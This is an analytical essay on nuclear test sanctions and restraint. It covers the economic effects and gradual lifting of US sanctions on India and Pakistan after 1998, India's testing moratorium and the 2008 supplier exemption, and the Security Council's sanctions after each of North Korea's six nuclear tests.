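Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government on 12 October, the day after congressional negotiators had agreed on the bill's text. Both houses passed the bill within two days, and only one member questioned the relief for Pakistan on the floor. On 27 October Clinton used his new power to waive sanctions broadly for India, but for Pakistan he waived only the limits on bank loans and farm credits. The coup had already triggered a separate ban on aid to Pakistan.

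Most of the remaining Glenn sanctions concerned arms and sensitive technology. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, Bush waived them for both countries. Pakistan still faced restrictions over the coup, its unpaid debts and its missile programme.

### What the sanctions cost

Morrow and Carriere measured flows of money into each country, because sanctions on lending reduce investment first and affect total output much later. From April to June 1998, India's net capital inflow was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a fall equal to one per cent of GDP. Very little of this fall came from official aid. The sanctions stopped new commitments but did not affect existing loans, and World Bank project loans usually pay out over four to eight years. India's foreign aid receipts fell by only 5 per cent in the financial year after the tests,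 while nearly every kind of private investment dropped.

Private investors had other reasons to leave. The Asian financial crisis had begun in 1997, India and Pakistan might have gone to war, and India's June budget suggested that the government was losing interest in economic reform. To separate the effect of sanctions from these influences, Morrow and Carriere compared Indian share prices with those in the rest of Asia whenever there was news about sanctions. Indian shares fell 6 per cent against other Asian markets in the three days after the tests. They fell almost another 10 per cent after the United States announced the details of its sanctions on 18 June, and rose about 12 per cent after the Senate voted to exempt farm credits.

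The rise in July is the better evidence that investors cared about the sanctions. India bought little American grain, so farm credits mattered little to its economy. Investors were probably betting that Congress would soon lift other sanctions. The fall in June is harder to interpret, because the credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded India the day after the American announcement. Moody's mentioned the sanctions but mainly blamed the lack of economic reform.

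Indian shares fell about 27 per cent between the tests and the end of 1998, compared with 4 per cent in the rest of Asia, and they did not recover when Clinton lifted the sanctions. Morrow and Carriere reasonably conclude that India's economic policy did more damage than the sanctions, whose effect they call marginal but not negligible. India also had $26 billion in foreign currency reserves, enough to pay for six months of imports, and it raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. By October its reserves were higher than before the tests.

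Pakistan was much more vulnerable to sanctions than India. A decade of poor economic management had left it dependent on the IMF, which had agreed in October 1997 to lend it $1.56 billion in instalments. Its reserves in April 1998 were only $1.4 billion, and it needed about $2 billion from abroad that year to avoid running them down or cutting imports. IMF money arrives faster than the project loans India received, so a country that relies on it feels a suspension almost at once.

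After the tests, new private investment in Pakistan almost stopped. The rupee's open-market rate fell from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July. By then Karachi share prices had fallen 34 per cent more than those in the rest of Asia. Reserves were down to $458 million by early November, and growth for the financial year was 3.1 per cent, about half the government's forecast. The Islamic Development Bank had been arranging a $1.5 billion rescue from Arab lenders, but made the money conditional on Pakistan's relations with the IMF and the United States. By September it could offer only $200 million.

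Pakistan's government made matters worse on the day of the first tests by freezing all foreign-currency accounts. It wanted to prevent a run on the banks, but Pakistanis abroad immediately stopped sending money home.

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) gives much lower costs, especially for Pakistan. The commission, which studies trade for Congress, surveyed 269 American companies and trade associations by telephone, examined trade figures, and used economic models to estimate what the sanctions would cost if the president reimposed them. Its main model put the cost at $320 million for India, $57 million for Pakistan and $161 million for the United States. The Indian government estimated that the sanctions cost India about $1.5 billion in 1998, roughly a third of one per cent of GDP on Morrow and Carriere's figures.

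The two studies differ on Pakistan partly because they measured different things. The commission estimated the effect of American sanctions alone, and the United States had supplied little of Pakistan's aid, trade or investment. Morrow and Carriere included the G8's refusal to support IMF lending and the loss of confidence that followed, which a trade model would largely miss. The studies also used different growth figures. The commission reports that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4 per cent in 1998, but this is close to Pakistan's official figure for the financial year that ended that June, only a month after the tests. If the commission used that figure, it would reflect little of the sanctions' effect.

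The trade figures support the commission's caution, though. American exports to Pakistan fell by 41 per cent in 1998, but the commission attributes this to spending cuts that Pakistan had begun in 1997 under its IMF agreement. Exports fell by another 54 per cent in the first quarter of 1999, after Clinton had lifted most of the economic sanctions. Pakistan was clearly heading for economic trouble before it tested, and the suspension of IMF support probably turned that trouble into a currency crisis.

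### Why the United States retreated

Pressure from exporters best explains the first step. According to the Arms Control Association, members of the House hardly mentioned non-proliferation in the wheat debate and talked instead about lost markets. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky complained that halting sales would affect dinner tables in Topeka, Kansas, but not in Islamabad. Congressional experts on South Asia told the association that business and farm groups were "key" to the July exemption, and the same groups supported both of Brownback's amendments.

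According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's model, stopping the farm credits would have left the United States about $27 million better off, because it was like removing an export subsidy. But wheat growers in Idaho, Oregon and Washington would have lost money, and they had senators to speak for them, while nobody lobbied for the small gain to everyone else.

India also had growing support in Washington. The number of Indian-Americans had tripled since 1980 to about 1.2 million, and by mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House belonged to a caucus that promoted relations with India. This support cannot explain the relief for Pakistan, whose community in the United States was a tenth as large. The administration sought relief for both countries through the Senate, partly to avoid a separate vote in the House, where India's supporters might have objected to helping Pakistan.

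Divisions among allies made the sanctions harder to defend. If French or Australian companies could take the business, American exporters could argue that they were losing sales for the sake of a gesture. American companies told the commission that foreign customers increasingly saw them as unreliable suppliers. But the order of events suggests that this was not the main cause. Other governments had supported the United States most firmly on international loans, yet the administration itself began to back down on loans less than six weeks after the G8 agreement. Japan followed in August, when it said it would vote to ease the IMF's restrictions on Pakistan, though it reportedly still refused to resume its own aid until Pakistan signed the CTBT.

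The administration backed down on those loans because the sanctions were hurting Pakistan too much. Pakistan owed $32 billion abroad and might have defaulted. Senator Richard Lugar warned in June that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interests, and American officials worried that a bankrupt government might sell nuclear technology to Iran or fall to Islamic radicals. Pakistan's bomb made the sanctions riskier and gave the United States a strong interest in keeping the Pakistani government solvent.

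The sanctions were lifted in stages, and the attacks of September 2001 explain only part of the last one. In August the Bush administration was already reviewing the sanctions, mainly to ease those on India, which Senator Joseph Biden, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had urged it to lift. Biden saw a case for helping Pakistan too, but wanted to resolve concerns about Chinese missile technology first. After the attacks, Bush waived the sanctions on both countries together. Pakistan got relief when it did because of the attacks, but India would probably have got it within months anyway.

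Strategy had been a reason to ease the sanctions since 1998, because many members of Congress saw India as a democratic counterweight to China. Congress passed the permanent waiver power in 1999 despite Pakistan's incursion into the Kargil area of Kashmir that summer and a draft Indian doctrine that called for nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

### Do automatic sanctions still deter?

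Morrow and Carriere think that Congress should have kept the sanctions automatic. They argue that the threat of sanctions, though it failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing, may have delayed both countries' tests by many years. They cite R. Venkataraman, a former Indian president, who said that India had prepared a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, and shelved it because of international pressure. He said that the same thing happened in 1995.

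Morrow and Carriere's central argument is about the credibility of threats, and they take it from Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to international conflict. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so once a state has tested and the threat of sanctions has failed, the government that made it has good reasons not to carry it out. A state thinking about testing can foresee this. The threat is more believable if the government cannot choose to drop it, so Morrow and Carriere want a law that gives the president no discretion. They add that automatic sanctions frighten investors sooner, which makes the penalty heavier.

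They do not claim that this would stop every state. North Korea, Iraq and, to a lesser extent, Iran were already too isolated for the Glenn Amendment to matter to them. The argument is about countries that trade and borrow widely and might one day reconsider a promise not to build nuclear weapons. Such a country would have to expect investors to react. If it also depended on the IMF, as Pakistan did, the United States could hurt it badly with the support of enough other IMF members.

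India and Pakistan tested even though sanctions were certain to follow. The Arms Control Association reports that most experts on South Asia, though not necessarily those on non-proliferation, thought the sanctions policy had failed. But counting tests can't show how often the threat of sanctions worked, because states that were deterred didn't test. Venkataraman's evidence doesn't show that an automatic penalty made the difference, because he spoke of international pressure in general. The 1995 case doesn't show it either, because India reportedly changed course after direct American diplomacy.

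Morrow and Carriere would allow waivers, if at all, only through a new act of Congress. That was already the rule when India tested in 1998, yet Congress passed the first exemption nine weeks later. The Glenn Amendment bound the president but not Congress, which was more exposed to pressure from exporters. The credibility that Schelling describes depends on someone being unable to back down, and the president was in that position only until Congress changed the law.

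The sanctions probably still have some deterrent value. Pakistan's currency crisis began within weeks, before Congress acted, and a government with low reserves could not count on relief arriving in time. A large country with ample reserves and many American suppliers has much less to fear. The waivers of 1998 to 2001 applied only to India and Pakistan, so any other non-nuclear-weapon state that tested would still face all seven sanctions, at least until Congress voted again.

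## Why have India and Pakistan not tested since 1998?

India and Pakistan each declared a halt to testing in 1998, and neither has tested since, but they made different commitments. Prime Minister Vajpayee announced India's moratorium that May. In 2008 the next government's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, still called it a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" (Rediff, *We remain committed to a voluntary moratorium on N-testing*, 2008), so India can end it without breaking a treaty. Pakistan has pledged not to be the first in South Asia to resume testing, according to an essay in South Asian Voices, a magazine linked to the Stimson Center. That leaves Pakistan free to test if India does, so India's decision would probably determine whether either country tests again.

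Neither country gave up experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Mainstream Weekly, an Indian magazine, reports that India declared its halt on the basis that it could continue tests the CTBT permits. Both countries have since developed subcritical tests and computer simulations, according to *Responsibility Over Rivalry*, an essay from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists.

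### The talks between Talbott and Singh

The Clinton administration wanted India to sign the CTBT because India could end a moratorium at any time. In June 1998 Strobe Talbott opened talks with Jaswant Singh, a confidant of Vajpayee who became external affairs minister that December. By September 2000 they had met fourteen times in seven countries, according to Brookings' summary of Talbott's memoir, *Engaging India*.

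Talbott began by demanding that India sign the CTBT, stop producing fissile material, limit its missiles, adopt "world class" export controls and resume talks with Pakistan. He wanted India to keep only the types of missile it had already tested, and not to deploy them near the border or keep warheads on or near them. Krepon traces these demands to the communiqué that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had issued in Geneva in June 1998.

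According to Chaulia's review of Talbott's book, Talbott presented the list in Delhi in July 1998 and wanted India to sign the CTBT within a year. The Arms Control Association's review leaves out the item on talks with Pakistan and concludes that he achieved none of the other four while in office.

India later met the demand on export controls by passing a law in 2005 and bringing its rules into line with those of the main nuclear exporters. It supports negotiations for a treaty on fissile material but was still producing the material in 2008, according to Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association (*Text, Analysis, and Response to NSG "Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation"*). India ignored the proposed missile limits, and The Week's *India's nuclear crossroads* (2025) describes the long-range and submarine-launched missiles India has developed since.

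The CTBT remained under discussion longest, and Krepon's comparison of Talbott's and Singh's memoirs shows that they differ on how close India came to signing. Talbott recalls a series of assurances from Singh. In June 1998 Singh suggested that India might accept the letter of the treaty if the United States lifted its sanctions. In August he showed Talbott a letter in which Vajpayee promised Clinton to work towards a decision on joining by September 1999. On the same visit Singh told Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, that Vajpayee had made an "irreversible" decision to sign and had only to choose how and when to announce it. In January 1999 Singh gave the end of May as the date.

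Singh's memoir contains no such promises. He writes that India was moving towards the treaty "at our own pace", and that Indians widely saw it as unequal and coercive. He concedes he may have used "deflective ambiguity" in the talks, but says nobody could call this adherence.

Vajpayee's letter is the best evidence that India came close to signing, because he wrote it at the time and sent it to Clinton himself. But in it he promised only to work towards a decision. The firmer assurances were spoken and rest on Talbott's account, and no Indian official repeated them in public. Vajpayee may well have meant to sign in late 1998, but there is little evidence that he prepared his party or the voters for it. Talbott thought that Singh "lost out" to conservatives in the BJP. The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney, who is scathing about Talbott's diplomacy, also blames opposition at home (Chellaney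 (2008), in *Strobe Talbott*).

The pressure on India then faded. In May 1999 India discovered Pakistani troops in the heights above Kargil, and ending the resulting conflict became more urgent for Washington than the CTBT. In October the US Senate rejected the treaty, which made it awkward to urge India to sign. Clinton had been withholding a visit to the region as an incentive to sign, but he eventually went without getting the signatures.

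The sanctions also gave Talbott little leverage. Before the tests, an internal Indian assessment reportedly warned that the economy could come under serious stress if sanctions lasted more than six months, but the US Congress began to ease them after two months. Talbott wrote that India's strategy was to wait for the United States to tire and accept it as a nuclear-armed state. He later told an interviewer that Singh had achieved more of his objectives than Talbott had (Rediff's *Jaswant achieved more of his objectives than I*).

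### What a new test would cost

The 1999 law let the president waive the Glenn Amendment sanctions, but under section 9001(c), any waiver for India or Pakistan "shall cease to apply" if that country "detonates a nuclear explosive device". The president would also lose the power to issue that country a new waiver. The full set of sanctions would therefore return, and lifting them would take another act of Congress. The clause applies to each country separately, so Pakistan would keep its waivers if India tested.

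India would also risk losing its civilian nuclear trade with the United States if it tested again. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and technology in return for international inspections of its civilian reactors. This reversed three decades of American policy, and Congress had to pass a law, the Hyde Act, in December 2006 to allow it. The president's waivers for India under that law "shall cease to be effective" once the president finds that India has tested again, according to the U.S. Code. A president who wanted to protect the trade might have some room to delay that finding after a very small explosion, like the ones that India announced on 13 May 1998 and seismic stations did not detect.

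The trade agreement itself, which took effect in 2008, does not forbid India to test. James Green, a British international lawyer, rejects the claim that India gave up its right to test by signing it, though he thinks the deal makes a test much less likely for political reasons (Green, in *India and a Customary Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban*). He also disagrees with Bunn about customary law, because he thinks India has objected persistently enough to be exempt from any general ban on testing that may have developed.

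Article 14.2 of the agreement obliges the two governments only to consider whether a changed security environment, or similar actions by other states, led to the dispute. Either government can still stop cooperating, and can demand its equipment and fuel back if it pays for them. Harsh Pant and a colleague at ORF, a New Delhi research institute, overstate the text when they read it as allowing India to test in a "changed security environment".

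The American and Indian governments described the deal differently to their own legislatures. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament in August 2007 that the agreement fully reflected American assurances of fuel for the "uninterrupted operation" of India's reactors (Chellaney (2008), in *Bush administration's answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*). Five months later the State Department told Congress, in a letter that lawmakers agreed to keep secret, that these assurances were not "meant to insulate India against the consequences of a nuclear explosive test". A committee chairman released the letter in September 2008, just before the world's nuclear exporters met to decide whether they too would trade with India (Klug (2008), in *US would stop nuke trade if India tests bomb*).

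Those exporters belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members follow common rules on nuclear sales. The group required any customer outside the five to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, which in effect excluded India, Pakistan and Israel. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), members reportedly discussed conditions for exempting India, including that it sign the CTBT. The group decides by consensus, and some members had still not agreed after the first day of talks. Mukherjee issued his statement on the moratorium before the second day's session began (Pacific Forum, 2019).

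The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India on 6 September 2008. The text, which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken", among them "continuing its unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". The members adopted the exemption "based on the commitments and actions mentioned above". They did not specify what would happen if India tested, but any member can call for consultations if it thinks circumstances require them.

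Japan said in its own statement that if India tested, "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Most of the other governments that made statements that day agreed, according to Kimball, who expected suppliers to cut India off at once. He may have been too confident, because a supplier that wanted to keep selling could probably block a joint decision. Krepon notes that French and Russian commercial interests helped to break up the united front after 1998.

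### Did the thermonuclear device work?

India's best technical reason to test again is doubt about the hydrogen bomb it claimed to have exploded on 11 May 1998. Outside seismologists thought the official yield figure was far too high, and some Indian government scientists privately agreed.

The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops India's weapons other than the nuclear devices, compared the ground tremors with the yield that the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre had predicted. Its report, finished by October 1998, put the yield considerably lower. Late that year, Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, called a meeting of the two organisations and the heads of the armed services. Neither organisation changed its position, so Mishra took a voice vote. The Hindu's *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure*, which argues the DRDO's side, objects that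 the service chiefs had no expertise in measuring yields.

The dispute became public in August 2009. K. Santhanam, who had directed the preparations at the test site, said that the yield was "much lower than what was claimed" and that India therefore should not rush to sign the CTBT (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *India's H Bomb Revisited* (2009)). The next month he called for more tests (Deccan Herald's *Two more tests to improve H-bomb* (2009)). R. Chidambaram, the government's chief scientific adviser and one of the scientists behind the 1998 tests, replied that the critics had to back up their charge with scientific evidence (Varadarajan (2009), *'Fizzle' claim for thermonuclear test refuted*). This was hard to do in public because the DRDO report is classified. The point-by-point rebuttal that India's atomic energy department is believed to have written is also classified.

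Chidambaram was defending his own work and Santhanam was arguing against a treaty, so neither was a neutral witness. The seismologist Terry Wallace had no such stake, and his yield estimate for that day was a fraction of India's claim. The device probably fell well short of its design yield, but Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear strategist, thinks a definite conclusion is nearly impossible.

Bharat Karnad, a prominent Indian advocate of testing, argues that without more explosions India cannot reliably correct or modify the design. China also has more than twice as many warheads as India, with significantly higher yields, according to the essay in South Asian Voices. But Indian governments have known about the doubts about the design since 1998. Vajpayee's government heard them while Singh was still discussing the CTBT with Talbott, and kept the moratorium anyway.

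### Why the restraint has lasted

The penalties for a new test can't explain why India stopped. It declared its moratorium seventeen months before Congress passed the 1999 law and ten years before the suppliers' exemption. It did want relief from the sanctions of May 1998, but Krepon thinks economic growth has since "inoculated" it against such threats. The threat of losing nuclear trade is narrower but perhaps more effective. India is counting on nuclear energy to help power its economy, and Pant and his colleague think the suppliers have considerable leverage over its civilian programme.

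India could also stop because it had learned enough to build the weapons it most needed. Indian strategists have generally held that a small arsenal is enough, and fission bombs can make up such an arsenal. El Cronista's *Una potencia mundial modernizó su arsenal nuclear* reports a 2026 estimate from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that India may have assembled up to 190 warheads. Sethi says more tests might be desirable but "are not essential for the credibility of nuclear deterrence". The thermonuclear dispute limits this explanation, because India may still lack a thermonuclear weapon, which further tests would help it build.

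Pakistan's policy gives India another reason not to test. Pakistan would almost certainly respond to an Indian test with its own, and could improve its warheads by doing so, which would offset part of any advantage India gained. Pakistan's dependence on the IMF also discourages it from testing, but probably not decisively, since it tested in 1998 with a financial crisis approaching.

The debate of late 2025 is the best evidence that the testing norm also matters. On 29 October President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, and he later accused Pakistan and other countries of testing in secret. Several Indian commentators saw this as a chance for India to test. The academic Happymon Jacob wrote that if the United States tested, India "must seize the opportunity to conduct its own thermonuclear tests". In Magzter's *Opportunity for India in US Shift in Nuclear Policy*,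 Manoj Joshi called the unproven hydrogen bomb a "deep flaw" in India's arsenal. The commentator Sushant Sareen argued similarly. South Asian Voices (2025) quotes all three and opposes them, partly on behalf of the villagers near the Pokhran test site.

Jacob, Joshi and Sareen all wanted India to wait for the United States to test first. Waiting would not spare India the penalties in American law, because the clauses of 1999 and 2006 contain no exception for a country that tests after another. An earlier American test would mainly make it harder for other governments to condemn India and for Congress to insist on punishing it. The three evidently thought this political protection worth waiting for. They do not speak for the government, but their position suggests that the political consequences of testing first restrain India at least as much as the legal penalties do.

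The opening closed on 2 November, when the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions, according to CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*. Pant and his colleague still think India should consider either testing and promising to sign the CTBT afterwards, or building more warheads without testing. India seems to be moving towards the second option. By the *Bulletin*'s estimate, a new reactor could in theory produce enough plutonium for up to 35 warheads a year.

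NDTV's *How 'Laughing Buddha' In Pokhran Permanently Altered India's Place In Global Politics*, published amid threats of further strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, claims that many Indian experts believe India might have faced similar coercion without its 1974 and 1998 tests. This argument supports the past tests but gives India no particular reason to test again.

### Reward or compliance?

Critics saw the 2008 exemption as a reward for defiance. Kimball called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Other countries had given up nuclear weapons to qualify for the same trade, while India had joined neither the NPT nor the CTBT. He also warned that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation" in his *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, published by Outlook.

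India can also be seen as having complied with the CTBT without signing it. It has set off no nuclear explosion since May 1998, as the treaty would require, and it accepted an exemption that rests partly on that restraint.

The critics are right that India accepted no limit on its arsenal and kept enlarging it. But India had stopped testing a decade before it got the exemption, so the exemption did not cause the halt. Krepon attributes the exemption mainly to the Bush administration's wish for a counterweight to China. It more likely gave India more to lose by testing again. The halt was fairly easy for India to accept because an event ban did not require it to dismantle anything. Pakistan got no exemption and has not tested either, so access to nuclear trade cannot be the whole explanation, even if Pakistan is mostly following India.

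India cannot be sure that it would face the full penalties for testing. Ashley Tellis, a specialist in US-Indian relations, has argued that the United States should support India if it decides to test, because both countries want to balance China. According to the essay in South Asian Voices, there is little sign that Washington would do so. A president who agreed with Tellis could not keep the Glenn Amendment waivers in place after a test, but Congress could restore them as quickly as it first eased the sanctions in 1998.

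## What did North Korea test, and what did the Security Council do each time?

India and Pakistan each tested on two days in May 1998 and then stopped. North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017. The Security Council, which had only condemned India and Pakistan, answered each North Korean test with sanctions that every UN member had to apply.

### Out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

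North Korea had promised more than India or Pakistan had. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in a 1991 declaration with South Korea it promised not to test, make or possess nuclear weapons. International inspectors then found signs that it had separated plutonium for longer than it admitted. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors of a different type. That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. This history comes from NTI's *North Korea Nuclear Overview*.

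The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993. Kerr's *North Korean Test Provokes Widespread Condemnation*, written within weeks of the first test in late 2006, reports that the treaty's other members had not yet decided whether North Korea was still bound by it. Britain told the Security Council that North Korea had broken its NPT commitments, while North Korea's foreign ministry said that it had left the treaty and was no longer bound by it.

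China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States began negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear programme in 2003, but these six-party talks stalled in November 2005. On 3 October 2006 North Korea's foreign ministry announced that the country would conduct a nuclear test, and blamed American threats and financial pressure. On 6 October the Security Council warned that a test would bring universal condemnation, but North Korea went ahead three days later.

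### Six tests and six resolutions

The yields in the table come from NTI. North Korea's claims for the first five tests come from Snyder's *North Korea’s Testing Decade*, a review for the Council on Foreign Relations. The descriptions of the measures in the later resolutions come from the Arms Control Association and Kile's *International non-proliferation sanctions against North Korea*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

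| Test | Estimated yield | North Korea's claim | Resolution | Days after test | Main new measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 kiloton | Success with its own technology | 1718 | 5 | Bans on supplying heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods |
| 25 May 2009 | About 4 kilotons | More explosive power and better technology | 1874 | 18 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports and most arms imports |
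| 12 February 2013 | More than in 2009 (magnitude 5.1, against 4.7) | A smaller, lighter bomb | 2094 | 23 | Ban on bulk cash transfers and limits on banking |
| 6 January 2016 | Similar to 2013 (magnitude 5.1) | A hydrogen bomb | 2270 | 56 | Bans on exports of coal and iron, with an exemption, and of gold, titanium and rare earths |
| 9 September 2016 | 10–20 kilotons | A standardised warhead | 2321 | 82 | Annual cap on coal exports, and a ban on exports of copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
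| 3 September 2017 | 140 kilotons, perhaps up to 250 | A hydrogen bomb | 2375 | 8 | Limits on oil imports, and a ban on textile exports |

The Council took longer to agree each time until 2017, probably because the proposals increasingly affected trade with China, North Korea's largest trading partner. After the September 2016 test, members recalled their earlier promise of "further significant measures" if North Korea (the DPRK) tested again, according to UN News' *Security Council strongly condemns DPRK nuclear test* (2016), but they still took nearly twelve weeks to agree on those measures. In 2017 they agreed within eight days, after by far the largest explosion and after the United States gave up its demand for a full oil embargo.

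### What outsiders could confirm

The first test was so weak that no one could tell from the tremor alone whether it was nuclear. On 16 October, American intelligence announced that air samples collected two days after the test contained radioactive debris, which confirmed an underground nuclear explosion of less than one kiloton. The Security Council had adopted its carefully worded resolution two days before this announcement. It expressed concern at North Korea's "claim" and condemned the test it had "proclaimed". In 2009 the Council wrote that North Korea had "conducted" a test.

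North Korea had reportedly expected at least four kilotons, so the device probably fell well short of its intended yield. According to NTI, North Korea said in 2008 that it had used only two kilograms of plutonium. If that is true, it may have been trying for a compact warhead from the start. The CIA had judged in 2003 that North Korea could trust its simpler designs without exploding one, which also suggests it was testing something more ambitious than a crude bomb.

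The International Monitoring System and several governments' own instruments detected all five tests up to 2016. NTI takes this as evidence that the network can detect a secret test of more than a kiloton. Its detection of the first test, which was smaller than that, is encouraging, but North Korea had announced that test six days in advance. A state that wanted to hide a test would give no warning and might try to muffle the explosion.

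Outsiders could confirm much less about the devices. Seismologists cannot determine from a tremor how much a bomb weighed or whether it used fusion. Radioactive gases that leak from the test tunnel can help, but nobody produced conclusive readings after the January 2016 test. North Korea called that device a hydrogen bomb. The tremor was about as strong as the one in 2013, so most experts think the device was another fission bomb, and some suspect it was a smaller version of the 2013 one.

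North Korea's 2013 claim of a smaller, lighter bomb was equally hard for outsiders to check. That year the American Defense Intelligence Agency had "moderate confidence" that North Korea had nuclear weapons a missile could carry, but thought they would be unreliable. In a report leaked in August 2017, the agency was more confident and credited North Korea with warheads small enough for an intercontinental missile.

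North Korea's second claim of a hydrogen bomb, in September 2017, is much easier to believe. The first American estimate of the yield, 140 kilotons, was already more than the combined yield of the previous five tests. Just before the test, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong-un inspecting a peanut-shaped device that resembled a two-stage hydrogen bomb. American officials described the device tested only as an "advanced nuclear device".

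### A binding ban on a single state

After the 1998 tests, the Council demanded in Resolution 1172 that India and Pakistan stop testing, but it did not invoke Chapter VII. It did invoke Chapter VII in Resolution 1718, after North Korea's nuclear test. The Council determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security" and acted under Article 41, the part of Chapter VII that covers measures short of force (full text in United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2006). The resolution therefore placed legal duties on North Korea as well as on the states that had to apply the sanctions (Paulus and Müller, *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test*, 2006).

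The wording of resolution 1718 leaves a little room to argue that it does not oblige North Korea to stop testing. The Council "demands" that North Korea conduct no further test, whereas it "decides" that North Korea shall abandon its nuclear weapons, and "decides" more clearly creates an obligation. But a state that has given up all its nuclear weapons and programmes has nothing left to test. The Council also removed most of the doubt in 2009, when it described the second test as "in violation of resolution 1718" (United Nations, *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms Democratic People’s Republic*, 2009).

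This ban is stricter than the NPT in one respect, because no state can lawfully withdraw from a Chapter VII resolution. A member may withdraw from the NPT, and Paulus and Müller think North Korea may have been entitled to. The Council copied the treaty's obligations into its own resolution and demanded that North Korea rejoin, but it did not declare North Korea a member again.

Some lawyers argue that Chapter VII lets the Council take temporary measures in a crisis but not settle a country's long-term rights and duties. Paulus and Müller answer that the resolution dealt with a specific threat and left the wider settlement to the six-party talks. They also point out that North Korea freely accepted the UN Charter, which gives the Council its powers, and that the Council had similarly ordered Iraq to disarm in 1991.

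North Korea thus came under a binding ban on testing without signing the CTBT, and the ban had very little to do with that treaty. Resolution 1718 does not mention it, and in Resolution 1874 the Council only "calls upon" North Korea to join. Mexico had wanted the Council to commit every UN member to bringing the CTBT into force, but the resolution does not do so. The five permanent members hold vetoes, so the Council cannot impose the same ban on any of them.

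North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, called Resolution 1718 "gangster-like" and accused the Council of double standards for ignoring American nuclear threats. Pakistan had made a similar complaint in 1998. The objection to unequal treatment has some force, but North Korea was in a weaker position to make it than India or Pakistan, because it had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state and prepared its weapons while a member.

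Each new test also broke more of the Council's own orders. Resolution 2094, in a copy published by Better Regulation, describes the third test as a violation of Resolutions 1718 and 1874. After the fifth, the Council listed five resolutions that North Korea had defied. In 1998, by contrast, it had accused India and Pakistan of breaking a "de facto" moratorium. Against North Korea, the Council could complain of disobedience, the spread of nuclear weapons and a missile programme all at once. It also punished missile launches in much the same way as tests, so its unanimity is weaker evidence of a norm against testing than it first appears.

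### From luxury goods to whole industries

The first sanctions were narrow. Resolution 1718 banned states from selling North Korea tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons, along with anything that could help its nuclear, missile, chemical or biological programmes. The Council also banned luxury goods, to hurt the ruling elite, but left each country to decide what counted as a luxury. States had to freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in the weapons programmes and bar those people from entry. But the Council waited until April 2009 to name any targets, partly to draw North Korea back to talks, according to the sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker in an essay for Open Nuclear Network.

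In 2009 the Council extended the arms ban and set up a panel of experts to investigate violations. In 2013 it targeted banking and cash couriers. Many of the new duties required a state to act only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

The sanctions changed in kind in 2016. In Resolution 2270 the Council banned North Korean exports of coal and iron, regardless of the buyer or how the money would be used, except for trade for "livelihood purposes". That exception was vague enough to let a great deal of coal through. In Resolution 2321 the Council replaced the coal exemption with an annual cap and required buyers to report their purchases on a form. It also banned the export of statues. Resolution 2375 extended the export ban to textiles, North Korea's largest industry. It also barred states from issuing new work permits to North Koreans and capped sales of refined petroleum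 to the country at two million barrels a year.

The Council adopted three other sanctions resolutions over the same period in answer to missile and rocket launches:

- In Resolution 2087 (January 2013), it added names to the sanctions list after North Korea put a satellite into orbit.
- In Resolution 2371 (August 2017), after two tests of intercontinental missiles, it banned coal and iron exports completely and added lead and seafood.
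- In Resolution 2397 (December 2017), after another missile test, it cut the limit on refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year, capped crude oil at four million barrels and ordered North Korean workers home within two years.

The full ban on coal and the tightest limit on oil were thus punishments for missile tests. Resolution 2270 followed both a nuclear test and a satellite launch. The Council punished the two programmes together, so nobody can say precisely how much of the harm to North Korea was due to the nuclear tests alone. However, in Resolution 2397 the Council committed itself to cutting oil supplies further if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon or an intercontinental missile again.

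### Why China and Russia agreed

China and Russia could have vetoed any of these resolutions. Both opposed the tests, but they also used their votes to limit the response.

In 2006 the United States wanted to ban all conventional arms sales to North Korea, and its first draft invoked Chapter VII without mentioning Article 41. China and Russia objected to both the total ban and the omission. In the debates over Iran they had argued that a bare reference to Chapter VII could later serve as a legal excuse for war. The final text mentions Article 41 and limits the arms ban to heavy weapons. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, voted for it, saying that North Korea had "flagrantly" ignored the opposition of the whole international community, but he said China did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo. Russia stressed that the sanctions must end once North Korea complied.

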